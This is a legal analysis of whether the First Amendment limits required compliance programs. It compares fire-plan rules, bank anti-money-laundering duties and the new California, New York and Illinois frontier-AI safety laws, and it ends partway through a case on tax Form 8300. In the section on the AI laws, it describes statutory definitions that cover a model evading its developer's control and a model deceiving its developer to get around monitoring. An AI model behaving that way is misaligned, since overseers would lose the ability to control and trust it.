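# Mandated compliance programs in regulated industries as First Amendment precedent for AI safety protocol laws

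## Compliance programs and the First Amendment rules that could reach them

Many businesses in the United States have a *compliance program duty*, a legal duty to write internal policies for controlling a risk, follow them, and keep proof that they did. Banks write anti-money-laundering programs, hospitals write policies for guarding patient records, and nuclear plants write security plans. California, New York and Illinois now place a similar duty on the largest developers of artificial intelligence, which must write, follow and publish a *safety framework*, a document describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risk.

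The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from abridging the freedom of speech, and judges have long read it to also limit *compelled speech*, which is expression the government forces a person or company to make. A written compliance program consists of words, so a company could in principle object to writing one, but in practice almost nobody treats a bank's anti-money-laundering program as compelled speech. Yet the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, blocked a California law that required online services to report on the risks their products posed to children and on their steps to reduce those risks. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, trace that result to the court's view that the reports made businesses give opinions about harmful content. A bank's program also describes risks and the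 steps to reduce them. Much of the difference in treatment comes from how a court classifies the duty, because the classification determines how much the government must prove.

### The parts of a program duty

One statute usually contains several commands, and First Amendment law treats them differently. Suppose a state passes a law whose central requirement is that warehouses storing flammable solvents have a written fire plan. A thorough version of that law might include all of the following commands.

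| Part | What the warehouse owner must do | How it touches speech |
|---|---|---|
| Write | Draft a plan naming the fire hazards and the precaution against each | The owner composes words on a subject the state chose |
| Follow | Test the sprinklers and clear the aisles as the plan provides | Hardly at all |
| Record | Log every test and drill | The owner makes factual notes that stay in the files |
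| Report to an official | Send the plan, and notice of any fire, to the fire marshal | The owner speaks to one government reader |
| Publish | Post the plan on the company's website | The owner speaks to everyone |
| Keep secret | Withhold the location of the alarm controls from outsiders | The state restricts speech instead of compelling it |
| Open to inspection | Let the marshal read the plan and logs on site | Slightly; the main objection comes from the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches |

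### Coverage and protection

*Coverage* is whether the First Amendment applies to a kind of activity. *Protection* is whether the amendment bars a law that regulates covered speech, and some such laws survive review. Coverage comes first, which matters a good deal to the government because a court that decides a law regulates conduct and not speech may apply only rational basis review. Governments seldom lose under that standard, which, as the Congressional Research Service explains, requires only that the regulation be a rational way to address the problem.

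Nearly any act can carry a message if the person doing it explains it, so the First Amendment covers conduct only when it is inherently expressive, as flag burning is. In *Rumsfeld v. Forum for Academic and Institutional Rights, Inc.* (2006), usually called *FAIR*, the Supreme Court gives the example of someone who announces that he will withhold his income tax to show disapproval of the tax authorities. His announcement does not require a court to test the tax code against the First Amendment. Switching off a warehouse's sprinklers to protest fire regulation would not be covered either.

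Spoken and written words can also receive very little protection. *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the Supreme Court's most recent major statement of these rules, lists fraud, defamation and "fighting words" among the few historic categories in which a government may regulate content without automatically facing strict scrutiny, the hardest test. Even within these categories, the Court has sometimes applied strict scrutiny to a law that singled out one viewpoint.

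For compliance programs, the distinction affects how to interpret a lack of legal challenges. If nobody has challenged a bank's duty to write a program, the First Amendment may not cover that duty. The duty may also be covered but easy to justify, or banks may not want to sue the agencies that examine them. These explanations have different consequences for a new industry that has less reason to avoid suing its regulators.

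### Laws aimed at conduct

The government's easiest argument is that its law regulates conduct and affects speech only as a side effect, which lawyers call an *incidental burden*. The classic authority is *Giboney v. Empire Storage and Ice Co.* (1949). According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry on the case, a union picketed an ice company to make it agree to stop selling to nonunion peddlers, an agreement that would have violated Missouri's criminal law. Picketing is a form of communication, but Justice Hugo Black wrote that a state may outlaw a course of conduct even when people carry it out partly through spoken or written language.

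*FAIR* applied the idea to speech that a law compels. Congress had told universities to give military recruiters the same access to students as other employers, or lose certain federal funds. Law schools that opposed the military's policy on gay service members objected, among other things, to sending e-mails and posting notices for the recruiters. The Supreme Court accepted that even a notice giving only a room and a time is subject to First Amendment scrutiny, but it found this compelled speech "plainly incidental" to the regulation of conduct and upheld the law. Congress had not dictated what the e-mails said, and a school had to send them only to the extent that it did so for other employers. The Court compared the law to a ban on racial discrimination in hiring, which still regulates conduct even though it requires an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign.

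As a fallback, the Court applied the test for expressive conduct from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). That test allows a neutral regulation to burden speech incidentally if it promotes a substantial government interest that the government would achieve less effectively without the regulation.

A fire plan requirement is harder to defend than the recruiting rule in *FAIR* because it tells the owner what subjects to write about and applies even to an owner who would otherwise write nothing. Courts have still used *FAIR* widely. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a business-side critic, complains that judges have cited it to uphold a requirement that drug companies attest that a government-set price is "fair", along with rules on social media, vitamin supplements and tipping in delivery apps. The foundation argues that *FAIR* is a wartime case about raising armies. That is about half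 right, since the opinion did stress deference to Congress on military matters, but its passage on incidental speech rests on *Giboney* and on hiring law, which have nothing to do with war. The Congressional Research Service raises a more serious caution, observing that the Supreme Court has not often invoked the incidental-speech doctrine to uphold laws.

*Chiles* narrowed states' ability to regulate speech as professional conduct. Colorado had barred licensed counselors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counselor who only talks with her clients, sued, and the lower courts held that the state was regulating professional conduct. The Supreme Court reversed, 8–1. It held that a law does not escape scrutiny just because it *mostly* addresses conduct. A court must ask whether the law restricts speech only because the speech is integrally related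 to unlawful conduct, or restricts expressive conduct for reasons unrelated to its content, as a ban on outdoor fires does when a protester burns a flag.

A duty to write a plan doesn't fit either description comfortably. *Chiles* gives such duties more support in its discussion of informed consent. The Court said that laws requiring doctors to explain a procedure and its risks usually avoid the strictest test because the speech accompanies a separate physical act that would be an assault without the patient's consent. A plan that a business must write because it stores solvents is somewhat similar, because it also accompanies a physical activity.

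In the same opinion, the Supreme Court refused to let Colorado combine the separate traditions of medical licensing, informed consent and malpractice law into one broad new category of less-protected speech. A state defending a new compliance duty therefore cannot combine decades of bank, hospital and nuclear programs to establish an exempt category of compliance writing. Each older program can serve as precedent only for requirements similar to its own.

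Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, wrote in a concurrence that a content-based but viewpoint-neutral law would raise a harder question, because rules about medical care will generally refer to what someone says without being meant to censor. Most compliance duties are viewpoint-neutral. But the concurrence has two votes and is about doctors' and counselors' offices, so it is only a hint of where a future majority might go.

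### Compelled speech and strict scrutiny

If the conduct argument fails, a law that compels speech faces a line of Supreme Court cases that began in 1943, when the Court held that a state could not make schoolchildren salute the flag and recite the Pledge of Allegiance. In *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977), it held that New Hampshire could not make drivers display "Live Free or Die" on their license plates. Both states were requiring people to profess a belief, or something close to it. *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988) extended the principle to statements of fact, holding that North Carolina could not require professional fundraisers to tell potential donors what share of past collections had reached charity.

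The modern rule comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), known as *NIFLA*. California required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of them run by opponents of abortion, to notify clients that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court held 5–4 that the notice requirement probably violated the First Amendment. A compelled script changes what the speaker would otherwise say, so courts treat it as content regulation and by default apply *strict scrutiny*. Few laws survive this test, which requires the government to prove that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest.

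California had argued for a more lenient First Amendment standard for "professional speech". The Supreme Court declined to recognize one but named two situations in which it had been more lenient: required disclosures of factual, uncontroversial information in commercial speech, and regulation of professional conduct that incidentally involves speech. The clinic notice did not qualify as conduct regulation because it applied to every client and was not tied to any medical procedure. The Court added that the notice would fail even intermediate scrutiny because the state had exempted most other clinics without explanation and could have advertised its own services.

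All of these cases involve words that a person had to put before an audience, whether classmates, other drivers, donors or patients, and none involves a document that stays in a company's files or goes only to a regulator. A judge who applied them to an internal plan would be extending them. Under *Riley*, though, the government would have difficulty defending the requirement by arguing that the plan contains only facts.

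### Commercial speech and the *Central Hudson* test

Speech tied to a commercial transaction gets less First Amendment protection than other speech. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Central Hudson Gas & Electric Corporation v. Public Service Commission* (1980). After a fuel shortage, New York had banned electric utilities from advertising that promoted the use of electricity. The Court described *commercial speech* in two ways that do not quite match: expression related solely to the economic interests of the speaker and its audience, and speech proposing a commercial transaction. It allowed more regulation of such speech because sellers know their products and can check their own claims, and because the profit motive makes advertising hard to deter.

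The resulting form of *intermediate scrutiny* has four steps:

1. The speech must concern lawful activity and not be misleading. If it fails here, the First Amendment does not protect it.
2. The government's interest must be substantial.
3. The regulation must directly advance that interest.
4. The regulation must not be more extensive than necessary to serve it.

The Supreme Court struck down New York's ban at the last step, although it agreed that saving energy mattered. It also noted that utilities keep full protection for direct comment on public issues. A company's statement is therefore not commercial speech merely because a company made it. Sokhansanj and Arnold report that courts disagree about how far that category extends beyond advertising and similar settings.

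### *Zauderer* review

The most lenient test for compelled disclosure comes from the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*. An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. Most readers would miss the difference between fees and costs, and the state disciplined him for the omission. The Court upheld that part of the discipline. It reasoned that an advertiser's interest in withholding accurate facts about a service is "minimal" because commercial speech is protected mainly for the information it gives consumers.

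Under *Zauderer review* the government may require purely factual and uncontroversial information about the terms on which a service is available, if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome. The government need not choose the least restrictive means or address the whole problem at once. But in *NIFLA* the Supreme Court placed the burden of proof on the state and required it to show a harm that was more than "purely hypothetical". The Court struck down a second notice, which required unlicensed centers to disclose that they were unlicensed. It did not decide whether *Zauderer* applied, because the notice would have failed even under that standard.

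Lower courts disagree about when the *Zauderer* test applies. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, some courts apply it to factual commercial disclosures that serve many kinds of public interest. Others treat it as an exception to *Central Hudson* and apply *Central Hudson*'s stricter test when a disclosure does not qualify. A minority would limit it to disclosures that correct deception. Most disclosure laws survive when courts apply *Zauderer*.

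### One fire plan under four labels

Suppose a warehouse owner keeps excellent sprinklers and refuses only to write the required safety plan and post it online. After *Chiles*, the shrewd way to sue is to challenge only the writing and posting requirements, because the Court in that case considered how the law applied to the challenger and disregarded its many applications to physical conduct.

If the judge treats the plan as incidental to storing solvents, the state has to prove very little. Solvent fires kill people, so requiring a plan for them is rational, and the owner loses. The state would cite the informed consent cases and point out that anyone who stores no solvents doesn't need a plan.

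The same plan is vulnerable if a court treats it as compelled speech, because the statute dictates its subject and strict scrutiny therefore applies. Preventing deaths is surely a compelling interest, but the owner will argue that the state could instead inspect the sprinklers, set the width of the aisles itself, and publish its own warnings about dangerous warehouses. In *NIFLA*, the Court faulted California for ignoring an alternative like the last one. The state can reply that California already knew everything in the clinic notice, whereas only the owner knows what is on the shelves and how the staff handle it. That argument is strong for a plan sent to the fire marshal but weaker for one posted on a website, since the marshal could tell the neighbors what they need to know.

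To get *Central Hudson* review, the state must first show that the plan is commercial speech. That is hard to argue because the readers with the most at stake are neighbors and firefighters, who buy nothing. A customer deciding where to store goods is a better example. If a court agrees that the plan is commercial speech, either side could still win. The state would need evidence that posting the plan directly advances safety, and it would have to explain why a two-page summary would not work as well.

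Under *Zauderer*, a court would probably uphold a requirement that a warehouse owner's safety plan state the quantity of solvent on site and the date of the last sprinkler test. If the statute also makes the owner rate the danger to nearby homes, the owner can argue that the rating is a disputed opinion. A judge who limits *Zauderer* to correcting deception would also look for a false impression that the plan corrects, and there is none unless the owner has advertised the warehouse as fireproof.

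A court could classify the statute's requirements separately. It could treat writing the plan and filing it with the marshal as incidental to storage, but treat posting it online as compelled speech.

The Supreme Court also offered states some reassurance in *NIFLA*, writing in answer to the dissent that it did not question "health and safety warnings long considered permissible" or purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products. A notice on a warehouse door about flammable contents easily fits that description, but an internal plan fits it less well because it instructs staff and doesn't warn anyone outside the company. The word "long" may also matter. When Colorado invoked the tradition of professional licensing in *Chiles*, the Supreme Court called the licensing of counselors a relatively recent innovation because the first state bill dated only from 1976. Several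 compliance programs now in force began after that date.

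## What frontier AI laws require developers to write, do and publish

Three states now regulate the risk that an advanced AI system will contribute to mass deaths or enormous property damage. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, on September 29, 2025. He had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and the legislature agreed to rewrite it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amendments bring the act into line with California's. Illinois followed on July 6, 2026 with the Artificial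 Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315.

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), all three laws share one core template. Long passages match word for word, so the few differences are probably deliberate.

### Who and what the laws cover

The definitions of frontier models and developers are nearly identical in AGORA's archived copy of *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the rewritten RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 computing operations. A company that trains one is a frontier developer, and it is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

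*Catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
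- by evading the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The definition also excludes risks from information that people could already find elsewhere in much the same form. A developer can therefore comply without writing about biased output, misinformation or a chatbot's effect on one unhappy user.

Smaller frontier developers must publish a short report with each new model, report serious incidents, and avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But in all three states, the civil penalties for violating those duties apply only to large frontier developers.

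### The duties, state by state

The table lists what a large frontier developer must do.

| Duty | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, but January 1, 2028 for the framework and audit |
| Write a safety framework | Yes, on ten topics | Yes, on the same topics, "in detail" | Yes, on the same topics |
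| Follow the framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assess catastrophic risk | As its framework provides | As its framework provides | As its framework provides |
| Secure unreleased model weights | As its framework provides | As its framework provides | As its framework provides |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Alert an authority to imminent danger to life | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
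| Send officials summaries of internal-use risk assessments | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Same | Same |
| Publish the framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a report with each new model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Undergo an independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| File a statement of ownership and contacts | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
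| Protect whistleblowers and give them an anonymous channel | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

*Model weights* are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model. The duties in the rows on securing weights and assessing risk come from two requirements together. A developer must describe in its framework how it does these things, and it must then comply with the framework. No state directly orders a developer to guard its weights or to run a particular test.

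From January 2027, Illinois will require a large developer's report on a new model to summarize the risk assessments made under the developer's framework, but it won't require the developer to have a framework until 2028. This gap probably won't matter much, because California already requires a framework and New York will by then.

### Reports that go only to officials

Developers send incident reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, to a new office within New York's Department of Financial Services, or to both Illinois's emergency management agency and its attorney general. The laws define a *critical safety incident* as any of four events:

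1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them without authorization, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

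Only the fourth definition covers a near miss. If someone steals a frontier model's weights and nobody is hurt, the theft is not a reportable incident under these definitions.

In California, the 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours can start once the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so the developer can't extend the deadline by delaying a formal finding. The report gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and a short, plain statement of what happened.

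The quarterly summaries cover *internal use*, meaning a company's use of its own models, including unreleased ones. A model that writes code inside a laboratory could circumvent oversight there before any customer uses it, and without the summaries outsiders would have no way of knowing.

All three states exempt these summaries and incident reports from their public records laws, though officials may share incident reports with other parts of government. The public is entitled only to an annual report with anonymized and aggregated details. California's first is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's is due a year later, and Illinois's a year after that.

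### Publication and redaction

A large developer must post its framework on its website, review it at least once a year, and post any material change within 30 days along with a justification. Every frontier developer must also publish a *transparency report* by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, with basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. It can put all this in a system card, the document AI companies already tend to publish with a new model.

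Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* (Public.Law), which codifies the core of SB 53, a developer may redact what it publishes only when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. New York and Illinois allow redactions for the same reasons. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

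A developer might treat a model as dangerous once it passes a certain score on a test of bioweapons knowledge. The developer could remove that score from its public framework, arguing that the number would help someone evade its safeguards, and note that it had withheld a threshold for public safety reasons. No official has to approve that decision in advance. An attorney general could argue in court that the redaction wasn't necessary, but would first need some reason to suspect that the developer's real motive was to avoid embarrassment.

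New York's new office can adopt rules, and the legislature expressly allowed it to consider requiring additional reports or publications, including requirements that developers provide information after an incident and send their frameworks to the office.

### How Illinois checks compliance

Illinois is the first state to require frontier developers to hire an independent auditor (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). New York dropped audits and whistleblower protections from its final act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

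The auditor and the developer must not have a financial interest in each other. The developer pays for the audit but can't make the payment depend on the result. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may still forbid copying, restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read the material on site.

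The auditor then writes a report on whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls in detail. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact it. The auditor, a private firm that the developer chose and paid, is therefore the only outside reader with a clear right to the unredacted documents.

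The audit covers the Illinois General Assembly's requirements on frameworks, model reports and internal-use summaries, including the duty to comply with the framework. It does not cover incident reporting, which is in a separate section. Because the act doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the company's models are safe, an auditor who found that a company had faithfully followed a weak framework could report substantial compliance.

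### Where the state dictates the content

Developers have the least choice about what to write in filings that resemble forms. The statement that New York and Illinois require lists the company's names, offices, major owners and three contacts. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current statement, and the fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day. The basic transparency report is similar because it only records decisions the developer has made, such as which languages its model will support.

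The framework gives the developer far more freedom. It must cover ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, measures to reduce risk, the decision to release a model, the use of outside evaluators, security for weights, and internal governance. The developer decides what to say about each. No state sets the level of biological knowledge at which a model becomes too dangerous, specifies which tests to run, or forbids releasing a model that does badly on them. Developers must describe their approach to using outside evaluators, but the laws set no minimum level of use, so a developer could probably write that it seldom uses them.

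New York's wording is slightly stricter. A developer there must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while a developer in California or Illinois must describe how it "approaches" each one. An attorney general would find a vague description easier to challenge in New York, but it is hard to say how much easier because the act does not define "in detail."

Developers cannot choose which subjects to address. A company whose scientists consider loss of control unrealistic must still describe how it manages the risk that a model will circumvent oversight. Several provisions also require the company to give reasons or judgments. It must justify changes to its framework, explain redactions, say why an event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and summarize the results of its risk assessments. These requirements are more likely targets for a compelled speech claim than a requirement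 to disclose a release date.

### Departing from one's own framework

In all three states the attorney general can seek a civil penalty from a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". If a company promises in its framework to spend four weeks testing every new model for bioweapons risk, and then releases a model after two weeks of testing, it has violated the law, even though no state requires four weeks. A competitor that promised "appropriate testing" and also spent two weeks has a good argument that it complied.

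A developer can violate these laws by failing to follow its framework, even if it misled no one. The laws separately prohibit false statements about compliance with the framework, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. This exception doesn't cover a failure to follow the framework, though the size of the penalty depends on the severity of the violation.

California's and New York's legislators acted partly because, according to their findings, the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily but not all of them gave the public consistent and sufficient information. Making the promises in those frameworks binding also spares the state from writing technical rules for a technology that changes every few months, but it gives developers an incentive to promise less. For example, a cautious lawyer reviewing the four-week commitment would delete the number.

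Some features of the laws discourage vague frameworks. A framework must address every topic, competitors and journalists can read it, and in Illinois an auditor will look for deviations from it. These protections are fairly weak, because an auditor can't find a deviation from a promise the company never made. Developers must also describe how their frameworks incorporate national and international standards, and this requirement may do more in time if standards bodies write specific standards.

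A developer can also change its framework instead of violating it. It has 30 days after a change to publish the new version, so it could apparently relax a commitment, release a model the next day, and post the revised framework weeks later. It would have to justify the change publicly, and anyone at the company who claimed in the meantime that it was following the posted version would risk a false-statement penalty.

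The fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it. Bad publicity, or a finding that helps a plaintiff in a later lawsuit, could easily cost more.

### Federal bills and possible lawsuits

Congress may override some or all of these laws. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports in *Toward a Federal Framework* that the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI, even as state bills have converged on safety frameworks.

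In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Developers would keep many of the same duties under federal law. The Institute for Law & AI describes the draft's transparency and incident reporting rules as similar to those of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The draft would also create a system of independent audits under the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that would get $100 million a year. Federal duties would still raise the First Amendment question, since the amendment restrains Congress as well as the states.

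On July 23 Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) traces it to the June draft. The bill would require model cards, risk-management frameworks, audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments, with the burden depending on the developer's size (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

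Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have discussed a bill that would go further, according to a Reuters account relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The bill would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and override state AI laws. A company could challenge a block in federal court. The negotiators disagreed over who should run the safety tests, and they had published no text as of September 14. The White House issued an executive order on AI security shortly before the June draft, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but a federal power to block releases was still only a proposal in mid-September. None of the three state laws lets an official stop a release on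 safety grounds.

The state laws also address federal rules that don't preempt them. California and New York may accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident reporting rule in place of compliance with their own. Illinois will accept compliance with federal rules in place of compliance with its whole act if those rules include comparable audits.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have sued to block any of the three laws. MultiState suggests that New York's act may be easier to defend in court because it covers only models developed or operated in the state. All three acts are severable, so a judge could strike down one duty as unconstitutional and leave the others in force.

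## Bank records, reports and anti-money-laundering programs

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 makes banks collect information that helps the government find criminal money. The original act had two main requirements. Banks had to keep records, such as their customers' identities and copies of larger checks. Investigators could get these records only through ordinary legal process, such as a subpoena. Banks also had to report certain transactions without being asked, including cash transactions of more than $10,000.

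In 1992 Congress authorized the Treasury Department to require reports of suspicious transactions and written anti-money-laundering programs, and in 2001 it made the programs mandatory. Under section 5318(h) of title 31 of the US Code, a program must include at least internal policies and controls, a compliance officer, employee training and independent testing. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, or FinCEN, has separate program rules for eleven kinds of business, including casinos, insurance companies and dealers in precious metals.

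| Part of the duty | What a bank must do |
|---|---|
| Write | Draft policies and controls suited to its own money-laundering risks |
| Follow | Apply the controls, train staff, and have someone independent test the program |
| Record | Keep customers' identities and copies of checks and large transfers |
| Report to an official | Report large cash transactions and suspicious activity |
| Publish | Nothing |
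| Keep secret | Never reveal that a suspicious activity report exists |
| Open to inspection | Let bank examiners review the program |

### One suspicious transfer

Suppose a bakery's account normally takes in about $20,000 a month, mostly from card sales. Then it receives $240,000 by wire from a company unknown to the bank, and the owner asks to send most of it abroad the next day.

The bank's software flags the wire because it differs so much from the bakery's usual business. An analyst calls the owner, who says the money is for ovens but can't produce an invoice. The analyst passes the case to the compliance staff, who have to decide whether they suspect a crime.

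A bank that suspects a crime must file a suspicious activity report within 30 days of detecting the facts behind the suspicion, or within 60 days if it can't identify a suspect. If the suspicious activity continues, the bank can file a follow-up report after each further 90-day period. A bank that decides not to file a report doesn't have to write down why, although FinCEN had previously encouraged banks to do so, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports*.

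A cash report contains only facts such as names and amounts. In a suspicious activity report, the bank also has to explain why the transfer looks suspicious, so the government is making it give an opinion about a named customer. This requirement is uncomfortably close to the child-safety reporting requirement that the Ninth Circuit blocked in California. The main difference is that the bank gives its opinion only to officials, in confidence.

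### The ban on telling the customer

A bank may not tell a customer that it has filed a suspicious activity report about them. In September 2026, FinCEN and four banking regulators explained this rule in their *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers*. They said disclosure could alert suspects, discourage banks from reporting, and endanger the people who file.

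The ban still lets the bank ask the baker where the money came from, discuss the date and amount of the wire, and say that it is closing the account because it suspects fraud. The baker may well deduce from this that the bank has filed a report, but that alone doesn't mean the bank has broken the rule.

The ban on telling customers about a report directly restricts speech, since it forbids a bank to tell its own customer something true. Because the ban depends on what the bank says, a challenger would have a good argument for strict scrutiny. The government would reply that protecting investigations is a compelling interest and that the ban covers little beyond the report's existence. The ban would be harder to defend if banks also had to hide the underlying facts.

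### *California Bankers Association v. Shultz*

The leading case on the act reached the U.S. Supreme Court in 1974, before Congress had authorized either the program requirement or today's suspicious activity reports. Several individual bank customers had sued in federal court in California in June 1972, along with Security National Bank, the California Bankers Association (a trade group of 158 banks) and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The ACLU sued for itself and for its members who used banks.

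The plaintiffs mainly argued that the act violated the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches. A three-judge trial court agreed only about the reports on domestic cash transactions, and both sides appealed.

The bankers' association challenged only the recordkeeping rules. It argued that the rules violated due process because they were irrational and too burdensome, and that they infringed customers' First Amendment right to privacy and anonymity. Security National Bank, the ACLU and the customers challenged both the recordkeeping rules and the requirements to report foreign transactions. They relied on the Fourth Amendment, the Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination, and the First Amendment rights of free speech and association.

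The Court upheld the recordkeeping and reporting rules by a vote of 6–3. Justice William Rehnquist's majority opinion discusses the First Amendment only briefly, and only on the question of association. The ACLU feared that investigators would use its bank records to identify its members and donors. It relied on *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), in which the Court had protected the civil rights group's membership list from the state. Rehnquist answered that the government had demanded the information in the earlier cases, whereas nobody had demanded the ACLU's bank records, so its claim was premature.

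The ACLU's objection to the reporting rules was a little less speculative, because banks send those reports without a subpoena. But the ACLU had told the trial court only that it kept accounts at a Wells Fargo office in San Francisco. It had not said it made large cash transactions, moved money across the border or held foreign accounts, so the Court had no reason to think any bank would report on it.

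Near the end of the opinion, Rehnquist wrote that the plaintiffs had "failed to state a claim for relief under the First, Fourth, and Fifth Amendments", but he limited that conclusion to "the record in these appeals". A government lawyer could quote it as a First Amendment victory, but the Court did not decide whether requiring a bank to write a record or report is compelled speech. The Court also said in a footnote that it did not mean to imply that the claims it dismissed for lack of standing would succeed if the right person brought them.

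The due process ruling is more useful to a state defending a compliance program. The banks objected that the government was using them to watch their customers rather than regulating banking. Rehnquist replied that banks were not "conscripted neutrals", because they were parties to the checks they handled and benefited from the system. He added that Congress could require records without imposing a related rule of conduct. Recordkeeping duties were "scarcely a novelty", he wrote, and the Court had already upheld them in laws on wages and wartime prices.

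That reasoning suggests that the justices regarded business records as an ordinary part of regulation. It doesn't settle whether a freestanding duty to write is incidental to conduct under the First Amendment, and *Chiles* would now require a court to examine that question closely. The 1974 rules also dealt mostly with facts about transactions the bank had taken part in. Banks did have to exercise some judgment, since they could skip a cash report when an established customer's transaction was normal for its business, but they didn't have to write an assessment of their own risks.

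*Shultz* provides even less support for the ban on telling customers. The plaintiffs objected that the regulations did not require banks to notify customers about cash reports. The Court answered that banks were "left free to adopt whatever customer notification procedures they desire". Today, a bank that files a suspicious activity report may not tell the customer about it.

Justices Lewis Powell and Harry Blackmun cast two of the six votes but warned that extending the reporting rules significantly would raise difficult constitutional questions. Powell wrote for both that financial transactions can reveal a person's "activities, associations, and beliefs". Inflation has since extended the rules without new legislation, because $10,000 in 1974 bought what more than $60,000 buys now. In some areas near the southwest border, money services businesses must currently report cash transactions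 of as little as $1,000, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

Justice William O. Douglas went further in dissent, writing that "a person is defined by the checks he writes" because checks reveal a person's doctors, political allies, religion and reading. He was concerned about the customers whose lives the records exposed. An AI developer objecting to a safety framework would instead be complaining about what the state forces the company itself to say.

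### A compelled speech claim that a court did decide

Richard Sindel, a lawyer, received $53,160 in cash for one client and two cash payments of $10,000 for another. Federal tax law requires recipients to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 on Form 8300. Sindel filed the forms but left out who had paid him and on whose behalf. When the Internal Revenue Service demanded the missing details, he argued, among other things, that completing the forms would be compelled speech.

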